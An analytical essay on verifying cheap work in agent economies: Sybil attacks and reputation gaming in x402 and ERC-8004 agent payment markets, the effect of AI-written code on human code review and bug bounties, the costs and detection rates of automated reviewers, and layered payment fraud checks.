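*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes what one party can do in a peer-to-peer network by posing as many. These networks guard against faulty or hostile machines by giving the same job to several computers, which offers no protection if one party secretly runs them all. Likewise, if a buyer asks five agents to check a translation and follows the majority, anyone who runs three of them can decide the result.

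Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. For example, a network could make each member solve a hard puzzle to prove that it has its own computer. But a party with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member could pass as ten members. And unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, one computer can take it repeatedly under different names. A certifying authority can prevent this, but somebody has to pay K for each identity.

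Free names also weaken punishment. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modelled a large group of strangers who interact repeatedly and can change their names at will. A bad reputation is no threat to someone who can discard it, unless a new name is worth less than an old one. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment at first, and Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement in their model does significantly better.

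Suppose established translation agents earn one cent a paragraph, while newcomers earn 0.8 cents for their first 100 paragraphs. An agent that cheats and starts over under a new name then loses 20 cents in earnings, which deters cheating for a gain of 10 cents but not for a gain of $1. If newcomers could charge the full price at once, starting over would cost only the fee for a new account. The discount works like a deposit, except that honest newcomers never get it back. An entry fee would let buyers trust newcomers sooner, but it would keep out those who expect to earn little.

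### A market of one-cent payments

A new identity costs almost nothing in x402, the most widely used payment protocol for agents. When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with a price and the web's long-unused code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can open more accounts, known as wallets, and the ledger doesn't show who owns them.

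*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 157 days of x402 payments, from 23 March to 26 August 2026. About 163,000 buyers made 66 million payments to about 50,000 sellers. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The researchers did this work at Circle, which issues USDC, the stablecoin behind most x402 payments, and offers payment tools for agents. The paper proposes that buyers judge sellers from payment records alone, and Circle would benefit if they could.

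Many x402 payments may not be trade between separate parties. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 137 million of them on Base, one of the main blockchains for x402, over 280 days ending in June 2026. It classed 21% as fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed loop. Another 64% were between wallets with a traceable link, usually the same original source of funds. In one such group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the account that had funded the wallets. The 112 busiest paying wallets made half of all payments, but when wallets are grouped by operator, the three busiest operators account for half.

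Payments within a group aren't necessarily fraudulent, since a company that manages wallets for its customers may also fund them all from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore give a wide range for the independent trade. At most $20 million of the $44 million in total payments could have been independent, because the rest was provably fictitious. Only about $188,000 demonstrably went from outside a seller's own group to a service in x402's main catalogue.

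Ramji and colleagues say they removed payments that wallets made to themselves, but they don't mention removing payments between different wallets with the same owner. Nearly all the self-payments that Ling and colleagues found came from a burst in November 2025, before Ramji and colleagues' data begin. But the periods the two studies cover overlap by three months, so the 66 million payments probably include many that operators made to themselves through different wallets.

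### Where the $1 and the $0.0027 come from

Ramji and colleagues argue that existing ways of judging sellers don't suit such small payments. They cite third-party evaluators that charge fees and set minimums such as $1, about 100 times the median payment, and a reputation system where it costs $0.0027 to manipulate the median reputation.

The $1 appears to be the smallest job that one trial system accepted, not the price of a check. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for hiring agents over a blockchain. The buyer puts the payment in escrow, and only an evaluator can mark the job as complete. In the online discussion of the standard, developers testing one version with play money reported raising their minimum job from one cent to one dollar. Their fee was 0.5% of the job's price, and the evaluator received four-fifths of it. On a $5 job, the evaluator earned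 2 cents, roughly enough to cover the network fee, which the developers put at 1 to 5 cents. On a one-cent job, the evaluator would have earned less than a hundredth of a cent.

The developers later said in the *ERC-8183* thread that they had switched to a fixed fee, capped at the price of the job. On a tiny job, the fee can equal the whole payment.

Evaluation can cost less than this. Another developer in the *ERC-8183* thread describes a live system on Base that can automatically check whether a delivered file has the right structure. It splits each payment 93%, 5% and 2%, so if the seller receives the 93%, everything else costs 7% of the price. But a test job on that system took five blockchain transactions. At about a quarter of a cent each, a typical fee for a simple entry on Base, they would cost more than a one-cent job. Ramji and colleagues are right that this kind of evaluation is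 too expensive for the median payment, though the margin is much smaller than 100 to 1.

The trial also shows how easily an evaluator can confuse identity with quality. One evaluator's software scored a seller's wallet rather than the work the seller delivered. It gave the wallet 58 out of 100 and marked the score as unreliable because the wallet had no history. The software's developer decided that such a score couldn't justify a rejection, so the evaluator approved the job and the seller got paid.

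The $0.0027 is the median network fee for one rating of an agent on the Base blockchain, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents. Anyone can list an agent in such a registry, and anyone except the agent's owner or operator can rate it. Most agents have only a few ratings, so a single top rating is enough to raise the median agent's average to 90 out of 100. Having many ratings gives little protection, because the registry accepts numbers of almost any size. One rating of about −155,000 would cut the average of the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero.

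Ramji and colleagues quote this figure correctly but at one point apply it to rankings based on payment volume, which Xiong and colleagues didn't test. They also put the total number of ratings below 4,000, but Xiong and colleagues counted about 155,000 ratings from just under 4,000 reviewers.

An owner can get around the ban on rating its own agent by opening another wallet. Xiong and colleagues flagged 91% of the reviewers on Base as probable Sybils, mainly because their first funds came from a shared source. That figure may be too high, since unrelated customers of the same exchange or wallet company can also share a source. Their other evidence is more convincing. About 99% of the ratings on Base included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, and during the study 94% of the reviewers made no payments of the kind x402 uses.

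Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a real payment or task. But a payment is weak evidence if the reviewer and the seller are the same party, because the money comes straight back. Ling and colleagues put the network fees for all 137 million payments on Base at about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid them. So a useful rating must depend on money that a cheat can't get back.

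### Trust that passes through a known seller

Anduin, the rating system that Ramji and colleagues propose, bases its ratings on the buyer's own purchases. Suppose the clinic's agent is deciding whether to trust a medical dictionary service it has never used.

1. The system lists the sellers that the clinic has already paid. Here there is one, a translation agent that has received $4.
2. It finds other buyers who have paid the same translation agent. One has paid it $8 and another $1.
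3. It looks up which other sellers those buyers pay. Both use the dictionary, and have paid it $8 and $1.
4. It treats each of these amounts as the capacity of a pipe, and scores the dictionary by how much could flow to it from the clinic, through the translation agent and then the two buyers.

In the strictest version, the score is 4, because the clinic's $4 limits the flow. That limit leaves many sellers tied for first place, so the preferred version multiplies the clinic's $4 by the number of buyers who use both sellers. There are two here, so the limit rises to $8. Together the two buyers could pass on $9, which is more than the limit, so the score is 8.

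Now suppose a cheat wants a fake dictionary to reach the same score. It can create a thousand buyers and have them pay the fake dictionary as much as it likes, since it keeps the money. But nothing flows to those buyers until they pay the translation agent, and that money goes to somebody else. The fake buyers have to pay the agent $8 in total, whether there are eight of them or 800. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake seller's score can never exceed what the cheat has paid to outside sellers.

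Shopping sites often use collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers bought. The simplest version would count the two buyers as two votes for the dictionary. The cheat could outvote them with three fake buyers, each making the smallest payment the translation agent accepts.

Ramji and colleagues tested the methods on 813 buyers. Each buyer had a purchase history from the previous 90 days. In the next 30 days, each paid a seller that it had not used before but at least two other buyers had. The researchers checked how often each method ranked that seller first out of an average of 381 candidates. They then calculated how much a cheat would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers.

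| Method | Next seller ranked first | Cost of taking first place | Share of the buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Anduin, counting payments and fees | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20% |
| Anduin, giving large payments less weight | 23.6% | not reported | not reported |

The two best-known results, 23.6% and 20%, belong to different versions of the system. In accuracy, neither version differs from collaborative filtering by more than about three buyers out of 813. Anduin's advantage is that it costs 23 times as much to manipulate. (Ranking sellers by their number of buyers looks even safer, but a place in the top 25 costs only $310.)

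A cheat would profit if it could divert more than 20% of these buyers' spending to itself. A cheat that chose its targets could profit by diverting a smaller share. The largest buyer spent $12,612, and taking first place in its ranking would cost $291, or 2.3% of that. Reaching the top five might be enough if agents choose from a shortlist, and doing so for all 813 buyers would cost 4% of their spending.

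Even these cost estimates may be too high. The version with the 20% figure adds a network fee of 1.7 cents to every payment, assuming the cheat pays it, but on x402 the facilitator usually does. A one-cent payment to an honest seller would then count as 2.7 cents of trust, and faking a reputation could cost less than half as much as reported. Leaving fees out of the score would fix this, and accuracy would worsen only slightly, with the 20% figure rising to 22.5%. The cheat also receives the services it pays honest sellers for, so the fake reputation costs it little if it needed them anyway. The proof assumes that the cheat controls none of the sellers the buyer already pays. A dishonest seller among them could return the fake buyers' money.

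Newcomers get little from the system. A buyer with no purchases has no known sellers from which the system can infer trust, and a new seller has no score for a buyer until another buyer who shares a supplier with them tries it. Of about 137,000 buyers in the 90-day history, fewer than 3,700 bought anything in the following month, and the 813 test cases equal only 0.6% of the buyers in that history. Some buyers in the test cases may have been paying another wallet of the same owner, which would be easy to predict but would not be evidence of trust.

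The score measures popularity, and the test checks only whether the score predicts the next purchase, not whether the purchase was any good. In just over half of the buyer–seller pairs, the buyer paid only once. A clinic that bought one paragraph, found it useless and never returned would still raise the seller's score. Counting the days on which a buyer came back would partly solve this, and that count predicted the next seller best, at 25.5%. Ramji and colleagues left it out of the cost comparison because they couldn't put a price on making a cheat wait.

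### What the other schemes prove

Registries help buyers find agents, but an entry proves little. By mid-May 2026, people had registered about 173,000 agents under ERC-8004 on the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied. Between 3% and 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description that listed a service. The standard also provides for a register of independent checks on agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no live version of it. x402's catalogue has a similar problem. Ling and colleagues found that its 25,163 offers on Base led to only 811 recipients.

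Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, compare several other registries, including the NANDA Index and the Agent Name Service. These can help confirm that an agent's name and address are genuine, but the agent's abilities are often self-reported. Goenka and colleagues have an interest in finding this gap because they are promoting a rival system that would test such claims. Their finding does, however, match what Xiong and colleagues measured. Standards for agents are also unsettled. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents were final, and Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure.

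A credential tied to a principal is a signed statement from an issuer that has checked who is responsible for the agent. It is the only one of these methods that directly gives an injured buyer someone to pursue. It also limits Sybil attacks if the issuer is trustworthy and recognises a principal who applies twice.

Deposits work even when nobody knows who an agent is. The developers of the trial system explain in the *ERC-8183* thread that evaluators must put up a minimum deposit and wait before they can take jobs, which makes disposable identities expensive. The system also picks evaluators partly at random, so a buyer can't choose a friendly one. This matters because, as one participant in the thread points out, the software can check that the seller and the evaluator use different accounts but not that they are different people.

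Payment companies have concentrated on the buyer's side. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and Google's Agent Payments Protocol create a record that a customer authorised a purchase. As TodayOnChain notes, the record doesn't prove that the customer received what they paid for. It mainly protects sellers and banks when a customer denies approving a purchase. It can also be cheap to add, because a bank has normally already checked its customer's identity.

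Web companies have the different problem of telling legitimate agents from impostors and unwanted scrapers. With Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that Cloudflare began supporting in 2025, an agent signs its requests and the website looks up the agent's public key in a published directory. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, also from 2025, uses the same kind of signature to help shops recognise approved shopping agents.

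| Scheme | What it proves | Who mainly pays | What it says about quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open registry (ERC-8004) | An account controls this listing | Whoever registers the agent | Nothing, unless the ratings are genuine |
| Credential tied to a principal | An issuer has checked who answers for the agent | The principal | Nothing directly |
| Deposit | Somebody has money to lose | The agent's operator | Nothing directly, but gives a reason not to cheat |
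| Payment authorisation (Mastercard, Google) | A customer approved the purchase | Payment companies, banks and shops | Nothing |
| Signed web requests (Web Bot Auth) | The request came from the holder of a listed key | The agent's operator and the website | Nothing |
| Payment history (Anduin) | Buyers with a supplier in common have paid this seller | Whoever calculates the ratings | Only that the seller is popular |
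| Evaluator (ERC-8183) | The chosen evaluator approved the job | Buyer or seller, through a fee | As much as the evaluator's check is worth |

A buyer can combine several of these methods, and for small jobs it makes sense to start with the cheapest. The clinic can reject unsigned work for almost nothing, and can require a credential if its sellers do enough business to spread the cost. Payment history can then help it choose among the remaining sellers. The clinic still has to check all or a sample of the translations, because the evaluator's approval is the only method in the table that depends on the work, and it costs too much for a one-cent paragraph.

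*Accidentally built ERC-8183*, written by the operator of a job market for agents, warns that fake sellers turn up sooner than expected and that defences are hard to add later. For jobs under a dollar, the operator recommends keeping accounts privately and settling them on the blockchain in batches, with full escrow only for more valuable work. Batching spreads the network fee over many jobs, but buyers must trust whoever keeps the accounts, which brings back the central authority that open markets were meant to avoid.

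## Evidence from code review

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, which shows the proposed change line by line. Colleagues read it, ask for corrections, and approve or reject it. Once they approve it, the programmer merges it into the main version. AI agents now write many of these changes, so code review records show what happens when the effort of producing work falls much faster than the effort of checking it.

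Code review is partly for finding defects, but it also spreads knowledge, because a colleague who has read a change can repair it when its author is away. Approval also makes a second person answerable for the change. Software can look for defects, but nobody on the team learns anything from its review unless they read it, and nobody can hold the software to account. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites work reporting that most of the issues people raise in review concern how easy the code will be to maintain, not whether it works.

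### A company that tripled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

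Developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters were already unusually productive. The researchers therefore compared each developer's monthly output with their own output before adopting AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same, including 113 who never adopted it. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The researchers would attribute only the rise from 22 to 30, or 36%, to AI. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because developers started in different months.

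By the researchers' preferred estimate, AI had raised a typical adopter's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Actual output per active developer rose more, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The rest of the rise happened for everyone at about the same time, and the data can't show how much of it also came from AI. Other statistical methods give smaller effects, some of which could be due to chance.

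These gains contrast with a trial by the research organisation METR, in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025. That result is now mostly of historical interest, but the age of the code may have mattered in both studies. The newer study found a gain of 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and only 12%, which could be chance, in older ones. METR's developers also worked on mature projects.

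Reviewers had to handle the increase whatever its cause. The company also had more developers by then, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
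| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

In absolute terms, people reviewed more pull requests than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 later. The number with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

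Much of the extra human review was approval without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, and it records who approved the change, but it doesn't show that the reviewer understood the code or would know how to repair it.

Review also got slower for the changes that people looked at closely. Among pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth at first took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times across the company recovered mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review, some through automatic approval.

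### Why a steady revert rate is weak evidence

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one. If lighter human review had let many more serious faults through, reverts should have become more common, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

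The revert rate is much weaker evidence that nothing was lost. Teams tend to revert a change when it breaks something soon and visibly. They are more likely to patch a small bug, and may not discover a security hole or badly organised code for months. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Somebody also has to notice a fault before the team can revert the change, and fewer people were reading the code.

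The revert rate also divides failures by a fast-growing total, so it can fall while customers experience more failures. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer had risen to 1.4 times their earlier number, but all pull requests had risen to 1.8 times, so the rate fell.

If quality did hold up, the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the AI-written code may have contained fewer faults. Or human comments may rarely have prevented the kind of fault that leads to a revert, in which case the company lost little by having fewer comments. A company needs to know which of these is true to judge whether it can safely cut human review. The clearest way to find out would be to send a random sample of changes through full human review and count the faults it catches.

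### How much of the extra code gets released

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, from the code they wrote to the software they released. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers with the full range of tools made 180% more commits (saved sets of related changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

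The release figure excludes agents that work entirely on their own, because they can't publish a release. Without those agents, the gain in commits is about 140%, still several times the gain in releases. The data cover only public projects and rely partly on Microsoft's internal records of who used its tools.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a chain of steps, each of which combines the output of the previous step with fresh effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, just as extra wheels are useless without more car bodies. At 1 or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of human effort. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which suggests that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort.

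If the previous step produces A times as much as before and human effort stays the same, their estimates imply that output at the next step grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises the next step's output by 43%. Multiplying it by ten raises that output by 59%, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more. The gain shrinks again at the step after that, where doubling the original code raises output by only about 25%.

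Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and the 0.25 suggestive. They fitted the model only to autocomplete, the oldest of the tools, which suggests code as a developer types. In the middle of the chain, newer agents did better than the model predicts, because they also help with some of the later steps.

It is tempting to blame review for the lost gains, but the figures for each step support that only in part:

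| Increase after adopting | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests opened | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| Agents supervised by a developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues count a pull request when a developer opens it, before other developers review it. With autocomplete, nearly all of the gain had disappeared by then, so review by other developers can't have been the main obstacle. Developers still had to work out what to build, fit the code together and check it themselves, and some of the extra lines may have been wordier code.

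With supervised agents, the gain fell from 65% to 20% after the pull request was opened. Review could account for some of that drop, but so could testing, packaging and deciding when to publish, which also come after this point. Release size matters too, because a team that publishes once a month and doubles the contents of each release shows no increase in the number of releases. The drop is therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of review than an estimate of it.

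Review did little to limit the number of merged changes at the company He and colleagues studied. Pull requests opened per engineer rose to 2.42 times their earlier level, and merged ones to 2.31 times. In Demirer and colleagues' model, AI output that nobody reviews is worth nothing, so a shortage of reviewers limits production. This company responded to the shortage by reviewing a smaller share of its changes. When checking can't keep up, either output slows or each change gets less checking on average, and output statistics measure only the slowdown.

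More releases don't guarantee more use either. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have time to find them, in which case faster code review wouldn't help.

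### What an automated review costs

Anthropic reviews nearly all its own pull requests with a service that it began selling in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, agents look for bugs in parallel, try to rule out false alarms and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average, and a person still has to approve the change.

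Data from He and colleagues allow a rough comparison with the cost of writing the code. In April 2026, the developers they studied used an average of $856 worth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Divided by 44.3 pull requests, that comes to about $19 per pull request. The table also assumes that an engineer costs $100 an hour.

| Check on one pull request | Cost | Ratio to $19 of computing |
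|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Bugbot | $1.00–1.50 | 0.05–0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5, as tested by Yang and colleagues | $2.97 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic's Code Review | $15–25 | 0.8–1.3 |
| An engineer for half an hour | $50 | 2.6 |

The most thorough automated review therefore costs about as much as the computing that went into the change. For a developer who opens 44 pull requests a month, it would roughly double the AI bill. Each review costs the same as 9 to 15 minutes of the engineer's time.

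At $100 an hour and 160 hours a month, a developer's time comes to about $360 per pull request, so a $20 review adds only about 5% to the total. The same review becomes more expensive relative to the work as people spend less time on each change, but its cost approaches that of the work only when agents write code with hardly any supervision.

Cheaper reviews are available, and prices change often. Cursor's *Updates to Bugbot for Teams and Individuals* (2026) announced in May that Bugbot would replace its fee of $40 a month per user with a charge for each review. A developer would pay $44–66 to have the same 44 pull requests reviewed. Under the flat fee, buyers could have another change reviewed at no extra cost, but with the new charge they have to decide each time whether the change is worth checking.

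Codacy, a competitor, found in its *AI Code Review Cost Simulator* (2026) that Anthropic's price was unchanged on 19 August and that three of the five companies it compared had changed how they bill between April and June. Google's reviewer was free during a trial period. GitHub published no price per review for Copilot, which now charges by the number of tokens used, according to Foley's *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (2026).

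Buyers can also choose how deeply to review each change. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes another deep review that typically costs $5–25 and takes 5 to 10 minutes, and recommends it for substantial changes just before merging. For quick feedback, it suggests an ordinary review that takes seconds to minutes and counts towards a customer's normal usage.

### What an automated review catches

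Anthropic says its engineers mark less than 1% of the service's findings as incorrect. That suggests few false alarms, although engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it. The figure also leaves out the bugs that the service misses, so it doesn't show what share of bugs the service catches.

The company also says that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16%. But it doesn't separate the service's comments from those of people, so the increase may mostly measure how much the service writes. Cursor, which like the first company sells the product it measured, reports that developers fix 80% of the bugs Bugbot identifies before merging. This figure again covers only the bugs Bugbot found.

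*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) shows how misleading such figures can be. The researchers gave several AI reviewers 174 old pull requests from open-source projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best systems, which ran on older models such as GPT-5.2, found about a third. These figures are approximate because other AI models did the scoring. The researchers compared one of those models with human experts, and it agreed with the experts' majority verdict on 72% of comments.

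Newer models do much better. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug. Reviewers had caught the bug before merging in half of them, and people had found it only after merging in the other half. The researchers let the AI reviewer explore the project's code but didn't tell it that there was a bug. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had identified 47.7%.

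Most of these researchers work at Microsoft, which sells coding tools and made the program that ran the models. They have some stake in the result, but less than a company testing its own reviewer. Neither their main results nor Pereira and colleagues' cover Anthropic's $15–25 service, so neither gives its detection rate. Yang and colleagues give one reason to doubt that a team of agents is worth a much higher price. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost, while prompting a single agent to explore more improved it by 5.8% at 1.1 times the cost.

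The break-even rule can show when a better model is worth paying for. Suppose 5% of changes contain a bug. Leaving aside false alarms and the cost of fixing the bug, each model in the table below is worth choosing over the one above it if a missed bug would do at least this much damage:

| Model | Cost per review | Known bugs caught | Damage at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $0.13 | 44% | $6 |
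| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.62 | 56% | $80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $2.97 | 72% | $290 |

For most commercial software, even the $290 is a low threshold, but it leaves out the time someone spends reading the comments. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review. At two minutes each, reading them would take about $21 worth of an engineer's time, seven times what the model cost. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote only about three. With reading time included, Claude Opus 5 is worth the extra cost over GPT-5.6 Luna only if a missed bug would do at least about $1,600 of damage, unless some of its additional comments are useful for other reasons. A company short of human reviewers may do better with a model that writes fewer comments.

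### Whether people still add anything

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Claude Opus 5 would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. The test was designed so that people had caught half of the bugs in it. Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 percentage points.

Removing human review altogether raises the share of bugs that get through from about 18% to 28%. The test can only include bugs that somebody eventually found, so both people and AI may miss more than these figures suggest.

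The 82.1% figure also holds only if people keep catching everything they used to catch, which is doubtful if they expect the AI to find the bugs or have twice as many changes to read. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. The AI reviews drew their attention to particular places in the code.

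People and AI find partly different problems in code. Yang and colleagues found that people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while AI was better at finding severe bugs. But the AI caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, compared with 64.2% of those they had missed. This suggests that some bugs are hard for both to find, much as different AI models tend to make the same errors.

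The researchers also tested 800 pull requests from two very large private repositories at one company, where the models' performance fell by up to 25.5%. A reader could see 46% of the bugs in the open-source projects from the changed lines alone, but only 23% of those in the private code, where finding the rest more often required knowledge of the wider project. Engineers get some of that knowledge by reading each other's changes. A company that hands most of its reviews to software may therefore gradually lose the people who could catch what the software misses, although neither He and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues followed a company long enough to test this.

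### When outsiders submit the code

A company pays for both writing and reviewing its code, so it has a reason to balance the two. Open-source projects usually let anyone propose a change, and the maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to review it. AI makes this imbalance much worse. Suppose an outsider's agent produces a change for $1 and a maintainer needs 20 minutes to read it. At $100 an hour, the review costs about 33 times as much as the change, and the outsider pays none of it. If nine out of ten such changes are useless, the maintainer spends three hours rejecting useless changes for each useful one.

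He and colleagues cite studies showing that projects accept changes written by agents less often than those written by people. They also cite research in which AI tools left more of the maintenance work to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

AI can also do some of the reviewing. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* examines 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. Many projects reached decisions faster when AI agents took part in the review, but review quality didn't improve. Faster decisions help overworked maintainers, particularly when the decision is to reject. The finding is an association, however, and projects may use agents more on changes that are easy to decide.

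A small project can afford an automated first reading. At the prices in Yang and colleagues' tests, 1,000 submissions a month would cost about $130 with the cheapest model and about $3,000 with the best, though $3,000 is a lot for volunteers with no income from the project. The tests measured whether a model finds a bug in a change that maintainers had accepted, but a maintainer overwhelmed by submissions needs to recognise changes that were never worth reading.

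The imbalance is worst when a project pays bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. Suppose a bounty is $500 and an agent can write a plausible report for 10 cents. Submitting reports is then profitable as long as more than one in 5,000 wins the reward. If a maintainer needs half an hour to investigate each report, the project could spend 2,500 hours of its maintainers' time, or $250,000 at $100 an hour, for every real flaw it learns about. Such a project would do better to close the programme, even though the real reports are worth having.

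If senders lose a $5 deposit when a report is worthless, reporting is profitable only when at least about one report in 100 is real, and the maintainers' cost per flaw falls to about $5,000. With a $50 deposit, at least about one report in 11 must be real, and the cost per flaw falls to about $550. As in markets for agents, though, a deposit shuts out some honest people. Limiting the number of reports from each newcomer fails if new accounts are free.

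Projects can also make the sender do more of the checking. A maintainer can ask for a short program that demonstrates the flaw, and run it in a sealed-off environment in seconds. An agent can often write a working demonstration of a real flaw, but not of an invented one. Requiring this program also turns away some true reports, because a flaw can be dangerous long before anyone has worked out how to trigger it.

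## Evidence from fraud detection

Banks and card companies have been checking huge numbers of small transactions for decades. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, covers about 111 billion payments made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area (the EU and three other countries). The average payment was €36. About 17 million payments, or 0.015%, were fraudulent. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, such as those on websites, and 0.003% for payments in person.

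Nobody could look at 111 billion payments, so payment companies check them in layers, starting with software that gives every payment a risk score. Microsoft's system for its online shops, described in *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud*, uses over 1,000 clues, such as the type of device and how many purchases the account made the day before.

Some payments then need stronger authentication, which under European rules requires two of three things: something the customer knows (a password), something they have (a phone) and something about their body (a fingerprint). In 2024, customers used it for 40% of electronic card payments, which made up 64% of the value.

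People investigate only a small number of cases. The card-fraud system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) raises a small, fixed number of alerts a day, so the investigators' workload doesn't grow with the number of payments. At Microsoft, the number of manual reviews fell from 550,000 to 240,000 between 2016 and 2018, while sales grew. Each review cost $3 to $20 and kept the customer waiting two to six hours. The Microsoft study doesn't give the total number of payments, so the share that people reviewed is unknown.

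### When to pass a payment to the next check

The break-even rule also determines which payments should go to the next check, with the chance of an error now coming from the previous layer's score.

Microsoft's system calculates the expected profit from approving a payment and from sending it to a reviewer. A simplified version leaves out the bank's decision and assumes that reviewers are always right. If q is the chance of fraud, m the profit on a good sale, c the cost of the goods and k the cost of a review, then

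profit from approving = (1 − q)·m − q·c

profit from reviewing = (1 − q)·m − k

A review is better than approval when q·c is more than k. Rejecting the payment earns nothing, so a review is better than rejection when (1 − q)·m is more than k.

Suppose a shop pays $200 for a tablet, makes a $100 profit when it sells one, and spends $3 to review an order. It should review any order with a fraud risk between 1.5% and 97%. If reviewers catch only 80% of frauds and turn away 5% of honest customers, the range narrows to about 5% to 68%. A $3 review is never worthwhile for a $5 video game add-on that costs the shop $1 to supply, because a fraud would lose the shop only $1. Microsoft used no reviewers for its Xbox games business, which is consistent with this calculation, although the study doesn't say this was the reason.

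The order of the checks also affects the cost. Microsoft asks the customer's bank to authorise a suspicious payment before a reviewer sees it, so that it doesn't pay someone to investigate a payment the bank will refuse.

Estimating the loss is harder, because a fraud can cost the shop more than the value of the stolen goods. Microsoft found that when its fraud rate rose by one percentage point, the share of payments that banks approved fell by about 15 points. At that rate, an extra $10,000 of fraud per $1 million of payments sent to banks would accompany a drop of about $150,000 in approved sales, many of them to honest customers. This is a correlation at a single company, and other things may have affected the banks' decisions. But it suggests that a shop will check too little if it counts only the stolen goods as its loss.

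### Why most alerts are false

Fraud is so rare that even an accurate score produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the score flags 90% of frauds and 1% of good payments. In a million payments, it flags 900 frauds and 9,990 good payments, so only about one alert in 12 is a fraud.

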